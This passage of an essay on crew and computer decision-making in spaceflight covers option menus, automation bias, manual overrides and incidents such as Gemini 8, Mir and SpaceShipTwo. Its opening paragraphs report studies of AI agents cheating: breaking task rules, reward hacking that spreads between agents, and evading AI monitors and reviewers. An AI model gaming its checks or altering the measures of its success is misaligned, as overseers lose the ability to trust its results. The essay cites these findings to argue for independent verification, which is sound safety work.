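Counts of cheating also depend on how much of it is detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or broke the rules. The researchers had not prompted any of the agents to cheat. They used another AI model to look for violations and treated their results as minimum figures, because the monitor could miss some.

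These tests don't show how often an AI would misuse a spacecraft's propellant. Most involve ordinary computer work, and the best models rarely cheat. A conventional program that compares three paths can't cheat, because it only calculates and ranks them. The danger comes from agents that can choose their own methods and change the systems that measure their success. An agent that plans an avoidance maneuver should therefore be unable to change the propellant estimate, the radiation limit or the rules for judging its plan.

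Adding more AI agents to check the plan may not help much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads between them. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated afterward.

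Vaid also found that 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new task with no examples to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. A group of agents that share their work could therefore fail together, as several flight computers can when they all run the same program. A separate, conventional program that recalculates the propellant, the dose and the collision risk from the original data would be a better check, because it would never see how the agents reached their answer.

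## How should a computer show a crew its options and their risks?

A computer should give the crew a few meaningfully different options, always including doing nothing. The crew should be able to compare each kind of harm separately, see how uncertain the figures are, and know how long they have to choose. For the debris example, Anderson similarly proposes that the computer present several paths with a "risk-reward analysis" and leave the choice to the crew. The crew would still not be fully in charge, because the designer of a list can steer the choice, and people often follow a computer's advice when it is wrong.

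### From a thousand paths to three

A computer could generate a thousand ways to dodge a piece of debris by varying the time, direction and size of a burn. It can then discard every path that is dominated, meaning another path is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. For example, if path D has a higher collision risk than path B, takes a day longer and uses more propellant, nobody who cares only about those three things would choose D.

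Discarding dominated paths requires no judgment about values, but it rarely produces a short list. If the paths' scores on different measures are unrelated, about 7 of the 1,000 will remain on average when the computer compares them on two measures, 29 on three and 76 on four. More remain when the measures conflict, as they do when a faster path uses more propellant. The computer therefore needs a second rule for choosing which of the remaining paths to show, and a designer's values can influence that rule without anyone noticing. A sensible rule would pick paths that differ widely, such as one with the lowest collision risk, one with the shortest delay and a compromise, rather than three versions of the same burn.

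A path may also look dominated only because the computer has left out a factor that matters. Path D might keep the antenna pointed at Earth, which would matter if someone on board needed a doctor's advice. The crew should be able to look through the discarded paths. The computer should discard a path only if it stays worse across the plausible range of every estimate.

Showing a crew an option that is clearly worse than another can distort their choice. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that when they added an option clearly worse than one of two others, more people chose the option that beat it. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect was hard to reproduce unless people were comparing numbers. A spacecraft's display would consist largely of numbers, so the effect could still occur there.

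### A sample display

The table shows how the computer might present the three paths from the earlier risk calculation, where path A is staying on course. The propellant figures, ranges and deadlines are illustrative.

| Option | Collisions per 100,000 | Crews lost to other dangers of the extra days, per 100,000 | Delay | Added radiation | Propellant reserve left | Can the crew undo it? | Time left to choose |
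|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stay on course | 100 (33 to 300) | 0 | None | None | 100% | Yes, by starting B or C in time | Happens if nobody chooses |
| B. Short burn | 10 (3 to 30) | 2 (0.7 to 6) | 2 days | About 2 mSv | 95% | Partly, with a second burn | 40 minutes |
| C. Long detour | 1 (0.3 to 3) | 90 (30 to 270) | 90 days | 86 to 112 mSv | 60% | No | 25 minutes |

Both risk columns show cases per 100,000 because few people can compare 1 in 1,100 with 1 in 10,000 at a glance. Radiation has its own column because crew members may weigh its delayed harm differently.

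The ranges in brackets are of little use unless the crew knows where the uncertainty comes from. Here, the computer might show that the debris has been sighted only twice and that a third sighting is due in 15 minutes. Both burns would still be possible then, so the crew could wait for better data without losing either option. If the third sighting were half an hour away, waiting would mean giving up path C.

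The computer should also tell the crew whether the uncertainty could change the ranking. Here, B has the lowest total risk everywhere within the ranges. The same tracking error affects both A and B, so if the risk of A is really three times higher, the risk of B is too. The crew could not easily work this out from the table, where the ranges for A and B almost touch and might suggest that the two could be equally safe.

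The display should also show when stopping would be dangerous. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals in 2023. One said their company let people abort a robot's operation to build trust, although doing so at the wrong time "could actually put the whole scenario at higher risk".

### How the design of a menu influences the choice

A computer influences a crew most by leaving options out, because people rarely look for an option it has not offered. In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy had pilots and airline dispatchers reroute flights around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool. In one version, people sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences, while in another the computer also proposed a route. When its proposal was poor, people who saw it were more likely to choose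 a poor route than those who had started with their own. NASA does not count choosing from a menu as manual control, partly because the same error can affect every option on the menu. A crew should therefore be able to sketch a fourth path and have the computer add it to the table.

The order of the options also matters, though less. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found that candidates in Ohio's 1992 elections did about 2.5 percentage points better on average when their names came first on the ballot. Ohio could even this out by rotating the names, but a crew that has trained with one layout needs to find things quickly. It would be better to fix the order in advance by a neutral rule, such as shortest delay first, so that the computer's recommendation does not determine which option comes first.

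Defaults can have a much larger effect. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out to refuse, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. A spacecraft always has a default too, because if nobody responds, either it stays on course or the computer carries out a burn. Before the flight, managers and the crew should decide which of these will happen, and the display should remind the crew of it.

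The wording of a risk can also change which option people choose. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery killed 10 in 100 patients straight away and radiation killed none during treatment, but more surgery patients were alive after five years. When the researchers described the results as numbers of survivors, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as numbers of deaths. The wording affected experienced doctors at least as much as patients.

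A crew choosing between paths A and C would similarly be weighing an immediate danger against a slower one. A designer could truthfully describe path A as "99.9% safe" or as "100 times more likely to end in a collision than C". Showing both outcomes, as 100 collisions and 99,900 safe passes in every 100,000, leaves less room for slanted wording. The table's name for path C, "long detour", is not quite neutral, and plain letters would be fairer.

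### Should the computer recommend an option?

The case for having the computer recommend an option is strongest when that option is best under every reasonable set of priorities, as B is here. A tired crew might misread the table, and it would be unreasonable to withhold the answer from them. The main argument against making a recommendation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, even when other evidence shows the machine is wrong.

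In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some also had a computer that warned of problems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When its recommendation conflicted with the instruments, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

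Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 study by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, though both groups were free to ignore the advice.

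These experiments show that bad advice does harm, but not that crews would be better off without advice. Suppose the computer's recommendation is right with probability a. The crew follows right advice with probability f, and when the advice is wrong they find the right answer anyway with probability c. They then choose correctly with probability

a·f + (1 − a)·c

Suppose a crew would choose correctly 85% of the time alone, 98% of the time when the computer gives correct advice (f = 0.98), and 35% of the time when it gives wrong advice (c = 0.35). The last two figures are roughly those in Skitka's experiment. A computer that is right 95% of the time would raise the crew's success rate to about 95%, while one that is right only 60% of the time would lower it to 73%. The advice helps if the computer is right more than about 79% of the time. A computer should therefore recommend an option in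 situations similar to those in which engineers have tested it, and show only the comparison of options in unfamiliar ones. However, it may not recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

Frequent recommendations may also leave a crew less able to cope when the computer fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by people's performance, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine).

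The second effect was much stronger, at −0.90, when the more automated system helped people choose an action and the less automated one only gathered or analysed information. A recommendation is the first kind of help, and a table of consequences is the second. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who choose for themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. But only two of the experiments behind the −0.90 measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the same team. The method also used only ranks, so the result doesn't show how much worse people did.

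One of the 18 experiments was an early version of a space experiment, *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. More automation improved their routine performance and reduced their workload, but they kept track of the situation less well. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. Their doubt is reasonable, since most participants in the 18 were students, but it applies to the benefits of automation as much as to the drawbacks.

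A compromise is to have the crew study the table and pick an option before the computer shows its recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind with 199 people who received advice from an AI. People followed wrong advice less often when they were made to think first than when they were simply given explanations, but they liked those versions least. The delay is reasonable when the crew has 25 minutes to decide, but a bad idea when it has two.

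### Tests with spacecraft faults

Nobody has published a trial with a crew of a menu of options for avoiding debris, but researchers have tested computer assistants that help astronauts diagnose faults and choose a repair. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Daphne-AT, an assistant from Texas A&M University that monitors readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, suggests possible causes of a problem and finds the right procedure. Twelve people each dealt with five simulated faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. With its help, they fixed more faults in less time and with less mental effort. Their overall awareness of the situation did not change significantly.

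The laboratory benefit did not carry over to more realistic conditions, where Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long crews took to resolve faults. Texas A&M Engineering reports that eight crews of four used it during 45-day stays in HERA, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center that simulates long missions. These crews included engineers and pilots, whereas the laboratory participants were graduate students.

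Daniel Selva, who leads the project, suggested a reason on the podcast This Week in Space (2025). In the laboratory, people working without Daphne-AT had a manual of about ten pages. The HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart that matched each pattern of symptoms to a cause and a procedure, based on the charts used on the space station. Selva thought the chart might be as good as the assistant, or even faster, for a simple or familiar fault. The HERA crews also had more training and weeks to practise, so the chart may not be the whole explanation.

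If Selva is right, a computer's menu is most useful for problems that nobody has prepared for. Its advice is also least reliable on those problems, and hardest to test. Selva's team has tried to make the simulated faults more complex by letting one cause another or having several occur at once. The team cannot reproduce the stress of a real emergency, because everyone in HERA knows that the air is safe.

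Astronauts have used simpler tools in space. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a seven-month trial in which space station crews, instead of ground controllers, managed a water analyser and some laptops. The software could detect 70 faults in the analyser and plan its use within ten constraints. The crews used the tools 22 times, and together with the software they managed the analyser successfully 88% of the time. That success rate is good enough for a water test that someone can repeat, but not for an engine burn. The trial had no comparison group, so the figure does not show how much the software helped.

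In another trial Frank describes, crews and flight controllers worked in a mock spacecraft with signal delays of up to 300 seconds, as on a mission to Mars. Longer delays generally increased everyone's workload. Planning and fault-finding tools, together with better displays and rules for communicating, reduced it. The researchers introduced these changes at the same time, so the benefit may have come partly from the communication rules.

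### When explanations help

An explanation can help a crew catch a computer's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy to help diagnose spacecraft faults. Each person worked once with explanations and once without. People performed better and trusted the agent more when they had explanations. The agent's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust.

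Ten people per group may be too few to reveal a difference in trust, but higher trust would not show that an explanation works. A higher average score would not be enough either, because an explanation that persuades people to accept good advice can raise the average even if it also leads them to accept bad advice. Researchers need to count separately how often people reject the computer's wrong answers.

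Some explanations make people trust a computer too much. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023) compared three styles of reasoning in tasks where people classified images and text with an AI's help. The inductive style, which uses similar examples, was the most persuasive, even when the AI was wrong. An astronaut who reads that a burn "worked in 40 similar cases" could also trust the advice too much if this case differs in a way the computer has missed.

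People are more likely to catch a computer's errors when its explanations are easy to check. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. On a spacecraft, "the fan has stopped, because its current is zero" is more useful than "confidence 94%" because the crew can go and look at the fan.

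Detailed explanations seem to be most valuable when the diagnosis is uncertain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed faults with two kinds of explanation from Daphne. The basic kind described in words how likely each cause was, while the advanced kind gave numbers and a detailed justification. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped especially in those cases. The experiment changed the numbers and the justification together, so it does not show which helped. Either way, the computer could keep its explanations short when one cause is clear and expand them when several are plausible.

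### Guesses from language models

A language model may give a confident answer when it has no basis for one, and how often this happens can matter as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses at 60% of the remaining ten, it gives six wrong answers and responds "I don't know" to the other four. If the second guesses at only 5% of the remaining ten, it gives about one wrong answer in every 200 questions, so it would suit a spacecraft much better.

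Daphne limits the problem by restricting what its language model does. According to This Week in Space, it does much of its question answering by looking things up in a database of the spacecraft's equipment, normal readings, known faults and procedures. Similarly, a conventional program should calculate every number in a debris menu, and the language model should only help the crew ask questions about the menu. Where the program has no estimate, the cell should read "unknown", so that the crew can allow for the gap instead of relying on a guess that looks like a calculation. Anderson did not test such errors and recommends studying whether crews can spot them in real time.

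### When there is no time to read

A menu is useful only if the warning leaves enough time to calculate the options, read them, agree on one and carry it out. The sample table contains about a hundred words and figures, so one person would probably need about half a minute to read it once, before any discussion. That hardly matters when the crew has 25 minutes to decide, but an onboard sensor might give them a minute or less, and the debris could arrive while they were still comparing options.

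If the crew has a few minutes, the computer should show one prepared burn beside the option of doing nothing and hide the rest of the table. If they have only seconds, it should act within limits people approved beforehand and explain its action afterwards. The professionals Smith and colleagues interviewed thought that decisions that are both urgent and safety-critical would have to be automated even in Earth orbit, where signals take little time to reach the ground.

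Designers can find the cut-off between these cases by timing crews in a simulator, and they should include people just woken by an alarm. They should allow for the slowest crews rather than the average, because a crew that runs out of time gets the default even if it would have chosen another option.

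## How should a manual override be designed?

A manual override should share as few parts as possible with the system it replaces. The crew should be able to use it while there is still time to save the spacecraft. The override should also block the few actions that would be disastrous at the wrong moment. Manual control has rescued some crews and led to serious accidents for others, often because of how engineers designed the controls and prepared the people using them.

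### Five kinds of override

An override can be as simple as a "stop" button or as elaborate as a second set of thrusters. The table lists overrides from weakest to strongest.

| Override | What the crew does | What it can survive | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks an action, such as an engine burn | A bad decision by the software, if doing nothing is safe | Any emergency that requires action |
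| Mode change | Switches the software to another task, such as holding position or backing away | A fault confined to one mode | Bad navigation data, or a fault in software that all the modes share |
| New target | Picks a different landing site or docking port | A poor choice of target, or a hazard the sensors missed | An error in the guidance that steers to the new target |
| Rate commands | Uses a hand controller to say how fast to turn or move, and the computer fires the thrusters | Failed guidance, and failed navigation if the crew can see where they are going | Failure of the flight control software or the thrusters |
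| Independent path | Flies with separate controls, electronics and sometimes thrusters | Failure of the main flight control system | Failure of any part the two systems share |

NASA's minimum for manual control requires both rate commands and an independent path. The Orion capsule's hand controllers send rate commands. According to NASA, when an astronaut twists one, the flight software reads the movement and selects which of 24 thrusters to fire. A backup set of switches lets the crew keep flying if a display or hand controller fails.

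Engineers can easily overestimate how independent a backup is. NASA gives the example of two quite different systems that draw power through the same conduit, so one cut disables both. An independent path also has a drawback, because a pilot who bypasses the flight computer loses its help in keeping the spacecraft steady, which Armstrong relied on during the first Moon landing. Crews should generally start with the weakest override that gets around the fault, provided they have time to try a stronger one if it fails.

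### A coded lock and a stuck thruster

The designers of the first crewed spacecraft distrusted the pilot more than the automation. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, Soviet doctors feared that weightlessness might drive him insane. Engineers therefore locked the manual controls of his Vostok capsule and put the three-digit code in a sealed envelope on board. They reasoned that a man who could open the envelope and enter the code was sane enough to fly. Several of his colleagues thought the lock dangerous and told him the code, 125, before launch, though he never needed it.

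The lock would have delayed Gagarin in an emergency, and testing that he could enter a number could not show whether taking over was wise. Four years after his flight, automated guidance failed on the Soviet Voskhod 2 before re-entry, and the crew had to line up the capsule by hand, choose a landing point and time the engine burn, according to *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* (Moore, Dilda and colleagues, 2019).

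The crew of Gemini 8 needed a control path independent of the system that had failed. In March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott had just docked with an uncrewed target vehicle, the Agena, when a stuck thruster on their own capsule made the joined craft roll. Controllers had told them to suspect the Agena if anything went wrong, so they switched off its control system and eventually undocked. Without the Agena's mass to slow it, the capsule spun faster, approaching one turn per second.

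Armstrong then shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with the re-entry thrusters in the nose, which had their own propellant. Cutting power to the stuck thruster closed it, but no command sent through the main system could have. With a display of which thrusters were firing, the crew might have found the cause before they undocked.

### What goes wrong when people take over

On June 25, 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev tried to dock a Progress cargo craft with Russia's Mir space station by remote control. Russia wanted to test whether crews could do this without an expensive automatic docking system. Tsibliyev, who had been in orbit for 136 days, took control when the Progress was 6 km away and steered using a television picture from its camera. Mission control had asked for the radar that measured the craft's distance to be off, so he had to judge its speed from how quickly Mir grew on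 the screen. He realised too late that it was approaching too fast. The Progress hit Mir and damaged a solar panel and the Spektr module, according to *Brains in space*, an article on how long missions affect spatial thinking. The module began to leak air, and the crew had to seal it off.

The first explanation was pilot error. Moore and colleagues report that later reviews also blamed fatigue, the missing radar data, and poor planning and training. Tsibliyev had asked to leave a sleep study because he was chronically short of sleep, but mission control refused. The manual controls worked, but he lacked the information and rest he needed to use them well.

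Tsibliyev knew from the start that he was flying, but a crew that takes over from a computer partway through must first work out what the computer has been doing. Rupert (2022), in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Technology for Moon Landings*, reports that pilots of high-performance aircraft need about 20 seconds to regain full awareness after a formation manoeuvre, and considers that too long for a lunar landing. Flying in formation is not much like landing on the Moon, so the figure is only a rough guide.

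Suppose a lander's automation fails while it is descending at a steady speed v. The crew needs t seconds before they act, and the engine can then slow the descent by a metres per second every second. To stop above the ground, they must take over at a height of at least

h = v·t + v²/(2a)

If a lander is descending at 10 metres per second and can decelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared, a crew that takes 5 seconds to respond to a fault needs at least 83 metres of height to save the lander. The minimum rises to 233 metres if the crew takes 20 seconds. Designers should calculate this height for the slowest crew they expect to fly, and provide an automatic response to faults that appear below it.

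The lander's height, tilt, sideways drift and remaining propellant all affect whether the crew can take control safely. NASA's exception for cases where switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic works only if designers identify those cases in advance and make sure the crew knows when one applies. If the automation is still working, it can level the spacecraft and steady its speed before handing over control.

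Mode confusion occurs when people are mistaken about what the automation is doing. The hand controller on Apollo's lunar module moved the computer's landing target in one mode and tilted the module in another. An astronaut who lost track of the mode could tilt the module when he meant to move the target.

In the 1994 crash of China Airlines Flight 140, mode confusion led the pilots and the autopilot to work against each other. While landing at Nagoya, Japan, the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the approach. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to push the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

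Two control systems can also work against each other in space. In July 2021 Russia's Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, and a few hours later its thrusters began firing by mistake. Thrusters elsewhere on the station fired to counter them, but the station turned about one and a half times before Nauka's stopped. A manual override should therefore disconnect the automation from whatever the pilot now controls, and the displays should make it obvious whether the pilot or the automation controls each part.

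### Rating how a spacecraft flies

An override is of little use if the spacecraft is too hard to fly. Engineers use the term handling qualities for the characteristics that determine how easily and precisely a pilot can do the tasks a mission requires, as NASA defines it. They measure them with a scale that George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. After flying a task, a pilot answers up to three questions. Was the craft controllable? Could the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? Was it satisfactory without improvement? The answers narrow the rating to one of four bands:

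| Rating | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | The pilot does the task well with little extra effort |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | The pilot does the task adequately but must work harder to make up for the craft's faults |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | The pilot keeps control but cannot do the task adequately with a tolerable workload |
| 10 | None | The pilot loses control during some part of the task |

NASA requires Level 1 handling when a spacecraft is working normally. It may accept Level 2 if the task is inherently difficult or a failure has degraded the controls. A crew could face the worst handling in an emergency, so it should also practise with degraded controls.

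A rating describes one task under one set of conditions, and averages can hide a serious problem. If two pilots rate a landing 2 and a third rates it 8, the average of 4 suggests a minor problem, even though one of the three could not land adequately. A good rating also doesn't indicate whether the system is reliable, as Starliner's thruster failures showed.

### Artemis II's piloting tests

Astronauts flew Orion by hand for the first time on April 1, 2026, a few hours after Artemis II launched. Orion turned itself around to face the rocket's spent upper stage and stopped about 300 feet (90 m) away. The pilot, Victor Glover, then took over and steered to within about 30 feet (9 m), using a camera to line up with a two-foot target inside the stage. After backing off, he approached a second target on the side of the stage. The test lasted about 70 minutes and ended with an automated burn that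 moved Orion away from the stage, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*.

NASA wanted this test because a spacecraft never flies exactly like its simulator. According to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026), Glover found that Orion was "very precise" and responded quickly when he moved the nose up, down or sideways, but rolled very slowly. After the mission he told reporters that it "flew better than the sim in all areas", Aerospace America reported.

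On the mission's fourth day, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying Orion in deep space for 41 minutes and compared two thruster modes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. One mode had six degrees of freedom, meaning movement in three directions and rotation about three axes. The other had three, which normally means rotation alone. Koch and Hansen were mission specialists, so the test also gave engineers feedback from people who might have to fly if the commander, Wiseman, and the pilot, Glover, were both ill. Wiseman and Glover were due to repeat the test on the way home, but flight controllers dropped that session, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 8* (2026).

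NASA does not appear to have published Cooper–Harper ratings from the flight. In earlier simulator tests, pilots generally gave Orion's docking tasks Level 1 ratings, and Glover's comments fit that result. But the crew knew in advance when they would take control, and the spacecraft was working normally. The flights therefore tested how Orion handles but provided little evidence about how a crew would cope with an unexpected takeover.

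### One mistaken action

SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built to carry passengers to the edge of space, broke apart over California during a test flight on October 31, 2014, because the copilot moved a lever too soon. The lever unlocked the "feather", a hinged tail section that swung upward to slow and steady the craft on the way down. Locks held the feather in place during the climb. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, was supposed to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but released them just after 0.8.

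Moving the feather required a separate control, so unlocking it was not meant to move it. But as the craft approached the speed of sound, forces on the tail overpowered the actuators and swung the feather up. Alsbury died and the pilot was seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*.

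Unlocking the feather during the climb was a safety measure, because it let the crew discover a jammed lock before they depended on the feather to return. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Alsbury was working from memory under time pressure, with vibration and forces he had not recently experienced. He was also an experienced test pilot known for following procedures well, so choosing a more careful copilot would not have been a reliable fix.

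The safety board found that the probable cause was a design failure. Scaled Composites, which built the craft, had not protected it against a single human error that could destroy it. The company had studied how pilots might respond wrongly to a malfunction, but not how they might cause one, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015). Later versions had a device that prevented crews from unlocking the feather at dangerous speeds.

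NASA's standard did not apply to this private flight, but its clause 4.3.3 covers such errors. It requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe. Designers must show this by analyzing what people could do wrong, and some hazards may require protection against two or more mistakes. Clause 4.3.4 requires the protection to work even after any single system has failed, when a crew is more likely to be busy and confused.

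Operators include controllers on the ground, who can also destroy a spacecraft with one error. In 1988 the Soviet Union lost Phobos 1, an uncrewed Mars probe, after a faulty command from the ground switched off the thrusters that kept it pointed at the Sun. A system that checked each command against the probe's situation could have rejected this one.

### Taking over after weeks in space

Weightlessness changes how the brain interprets signals from the inner ear, so astronauts returning to gravity can misjudge how they are tilted or moving. Shuttle commanders had this problem after only days or weeks in orbit. The first 100 shuttle landings were all safe, but Moore and colleagues found that a fifth touched down at speeds outside the acceptable range, and six reached or exceeded the limit for the main tyres. The fastest, at 224 knots (415 km/h), followed a head movement that briefly disoriented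 the commander.

Moore's team also tested eight astronauts, all men, after an average of 171 days on the space station. About a day after landing, they drove a simulated car along a twisting mountain road and around cones, and took tests of dexterity, attention and perception. Their driving was much worse than before the flight. They were also clumsier, judged tilt less accurately and struggled to do two tasks at once. They had recovered within four days of landing.

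Lack of practice did not explain the decline, because 12 people who stayed on the ground and also went about eight months between tests did not show it. Tiredness did not explain it either, since nine others drove normally after 30 hours with restricted sleep. But the study was small, and driving a car on Earth is a poor substitute for flying a lunar lander. Most of the astronauts also had 20 hours or more to recover, whereas a crew landing on the Moon would need to fly during the change in gravity. The Moon's weaker gravity might make that change easier, but nobody has tested this with a returning crew.

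NASA is now running a closer test, called Manual Crew Override of Vehicle Landing Following G-Transitions. In the study, which began with Crew-11, astronauts fly simulated landings near the lunar south pole before, during and after their missions. NASA says researchers plan to recruit seven people on flights of up to 30 days and 14 on flights of at least 106 days, plus a control group on the ground. The first Artemis landing crews will spend days or weeks in space rather than months, so the group of seven may be more relevant to them.

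*Overview of Human Research Program (HRP) Sponsored Sensorimotor Research* (Wood, 2024) describes simulated landings that each start under automatic control and then switch to manual. The researchers compare two ways of using the hand controller and two thruster strengths. Soon after returning to Earth, astronauts use a stationary simulator at the airport, and later a moving one in Houston. NASA has apparently not yet published results from these tests or from a simulated docking test that some of the Artemis II crew took after their return.

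*Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*, by McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues, describes a tablet task in which an astronaut supervises automated landings from a height of 1,200 metres. The astronaut should choose a new site if the planned one has obstacles or if the computer is aiming 25 metres off target. Meanwhile, they must keep four gauges within limits and respond to a communications signal.

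Diverting is the right choice in 25 of the 30 scenarios. This mix is useful for measuring how often people miss a hazard, but less useful for measuring how often they intervene needlessly. Astronauts who learn that most landings need their help may step in more readily than they would on a real flight, where the computer would usually be right.

### Keeping the skill

People also lose skills they seldom use, and automation leaves pilots less to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an operator who normally watches a machine gets little practice at running it, but has to take over when something unusual happens and the job is hardest.

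Some flying skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still scan their instruments and fly fairly well by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Astronauts should therefore practise detecting faults and deciding whether to intervene, as well as steering.

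Shuttle commanders had to make at least 1,000 practice approaches in a modified business jet. Some touchdowns still fell outside the speed limits, perhaps because an aircraft on Earth cannot reproduce the effects of weightlessness. On longer shuttle missions, crews also had a landing simulator on board. Wood reports that one commander said it reduced the effort of flying through vertigo, and that another noticed a tendency to lag behind the guidance and corrected for it. Two favourable accounts are weak evidence, so the lunar landing study includes practice late in the mission to test whether it predicts how crews perform afterwards.

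Crews can also train on the ground for disorientation. Wood describes a portable trainer that disturbs the sense of balance with a weak electric current behind the ears. In simulated shuttle landings, the current caused more crashes and more touchdowns at unacceptable speeds. Astronauts who had flown said it reproduced at least half of the disruption they felt after landing.

Vibrating devices on the body can also show people which way they are tilting. *Vibrotactile Feedback Improves Manual Control of Tilt After Spaceflight* describes tests with returning astronauts. *The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust* reports a ground experiment in which people using such cues got worse at balancing with a joystick when the conditions switched from imitating Earth's gravity to imitating the Moon's. After 16 consecutive attempts, they balanced about as well as they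 had under the Earth conditions. A crew has only one attempt at a real landing, so they need that practice beforehand.

Training should include landings in which the computer is right and the crew should not take over. If every session contains a fault, a crew may become quick to take over but poor at judging when they should.

### Easy to use, hard to trigger by mistake

Anderson surveyed 123 people, and the 25 who replied regarded an override that is always available as essential. "Always available" can't mean that every control works at every moment, because on SpaceShipTwo, Alsbury's lever was available when it should not have been.

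Designers can make accidental use less likely with a cover over a switch, a control that needs two different movements, or a lock that opens only in safe conditions, but each can also obstruct someone who urgently needs the control. Suppose a crew needs an override on 1 flight in 200, and being unable to use it then is always fatal. Without a guard, someone triggers it by mistake on 1 flight in 1,000, and one in five of those mistakes is fatal, so mistakes kill a crew on 1 flight in 5,000. A guard that prevents 90% of the mistakes makes the crew safer only if it stops them from using the override in fewer than 3.6% of the emergencies that require it.

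How much protection a control needs against accidental use depends on whether the crew can undo the action. Taking hold of a hand controller should be enough to start steering, since the pilot can usually give control back to the automation, but the controller should ignore a light bump. Shutting down the only engine or separating two parts of a spacecraft should require at least two deliberate steps. A confirmation box is a poor second step for an action the crew performs often, because they will learn to press "yes" without reading it.

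A lock that depends on the spacecraft's speed, height or attitude can prevent mistakes that a switch cover cannot. Alsbury meant to move his lever, so he would have lifted a cover too. But such a lock is also automated and can be wrong. With one fitted, a faulty speed sensor could have kept SpaceShipTwo's feather locked when the crew needed it to survive re-entry. The lock therefore needs more than one source of data and a separate, guarded way for the crew to force it open. The crew should practise using this override before the flight and should not have to retrieve a code from an envelope to use it.

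## Do distance from Earth and better AI change who should decide?

A signal takes up to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so mission control could not help a crew there with urgent decisions. The crew, software or both would have to make them. Better AI strengthens the case for letting software make technical decisions. But it cannot determine how much danger a crew should accept or who should be held responsible for a bad outcome, so people should keep those decisions however far they travel.

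### How long a crew waits for an answer

A message from Earth reaches the space station almost at once, but one sent to the Moon's surface may take about 3 to 10 seconds (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*). Light covers the distance to the Moon in 1.3 seconds, and relays and processing add the rest.

In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay on four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. It peaked at 21 to 22 minutes each way. At that point, a crew would wait up to 44 minutes for an answer to a question, even if someone on Earth replied instantly. That is slightly longer than Anderson's figure of 40 minutes.

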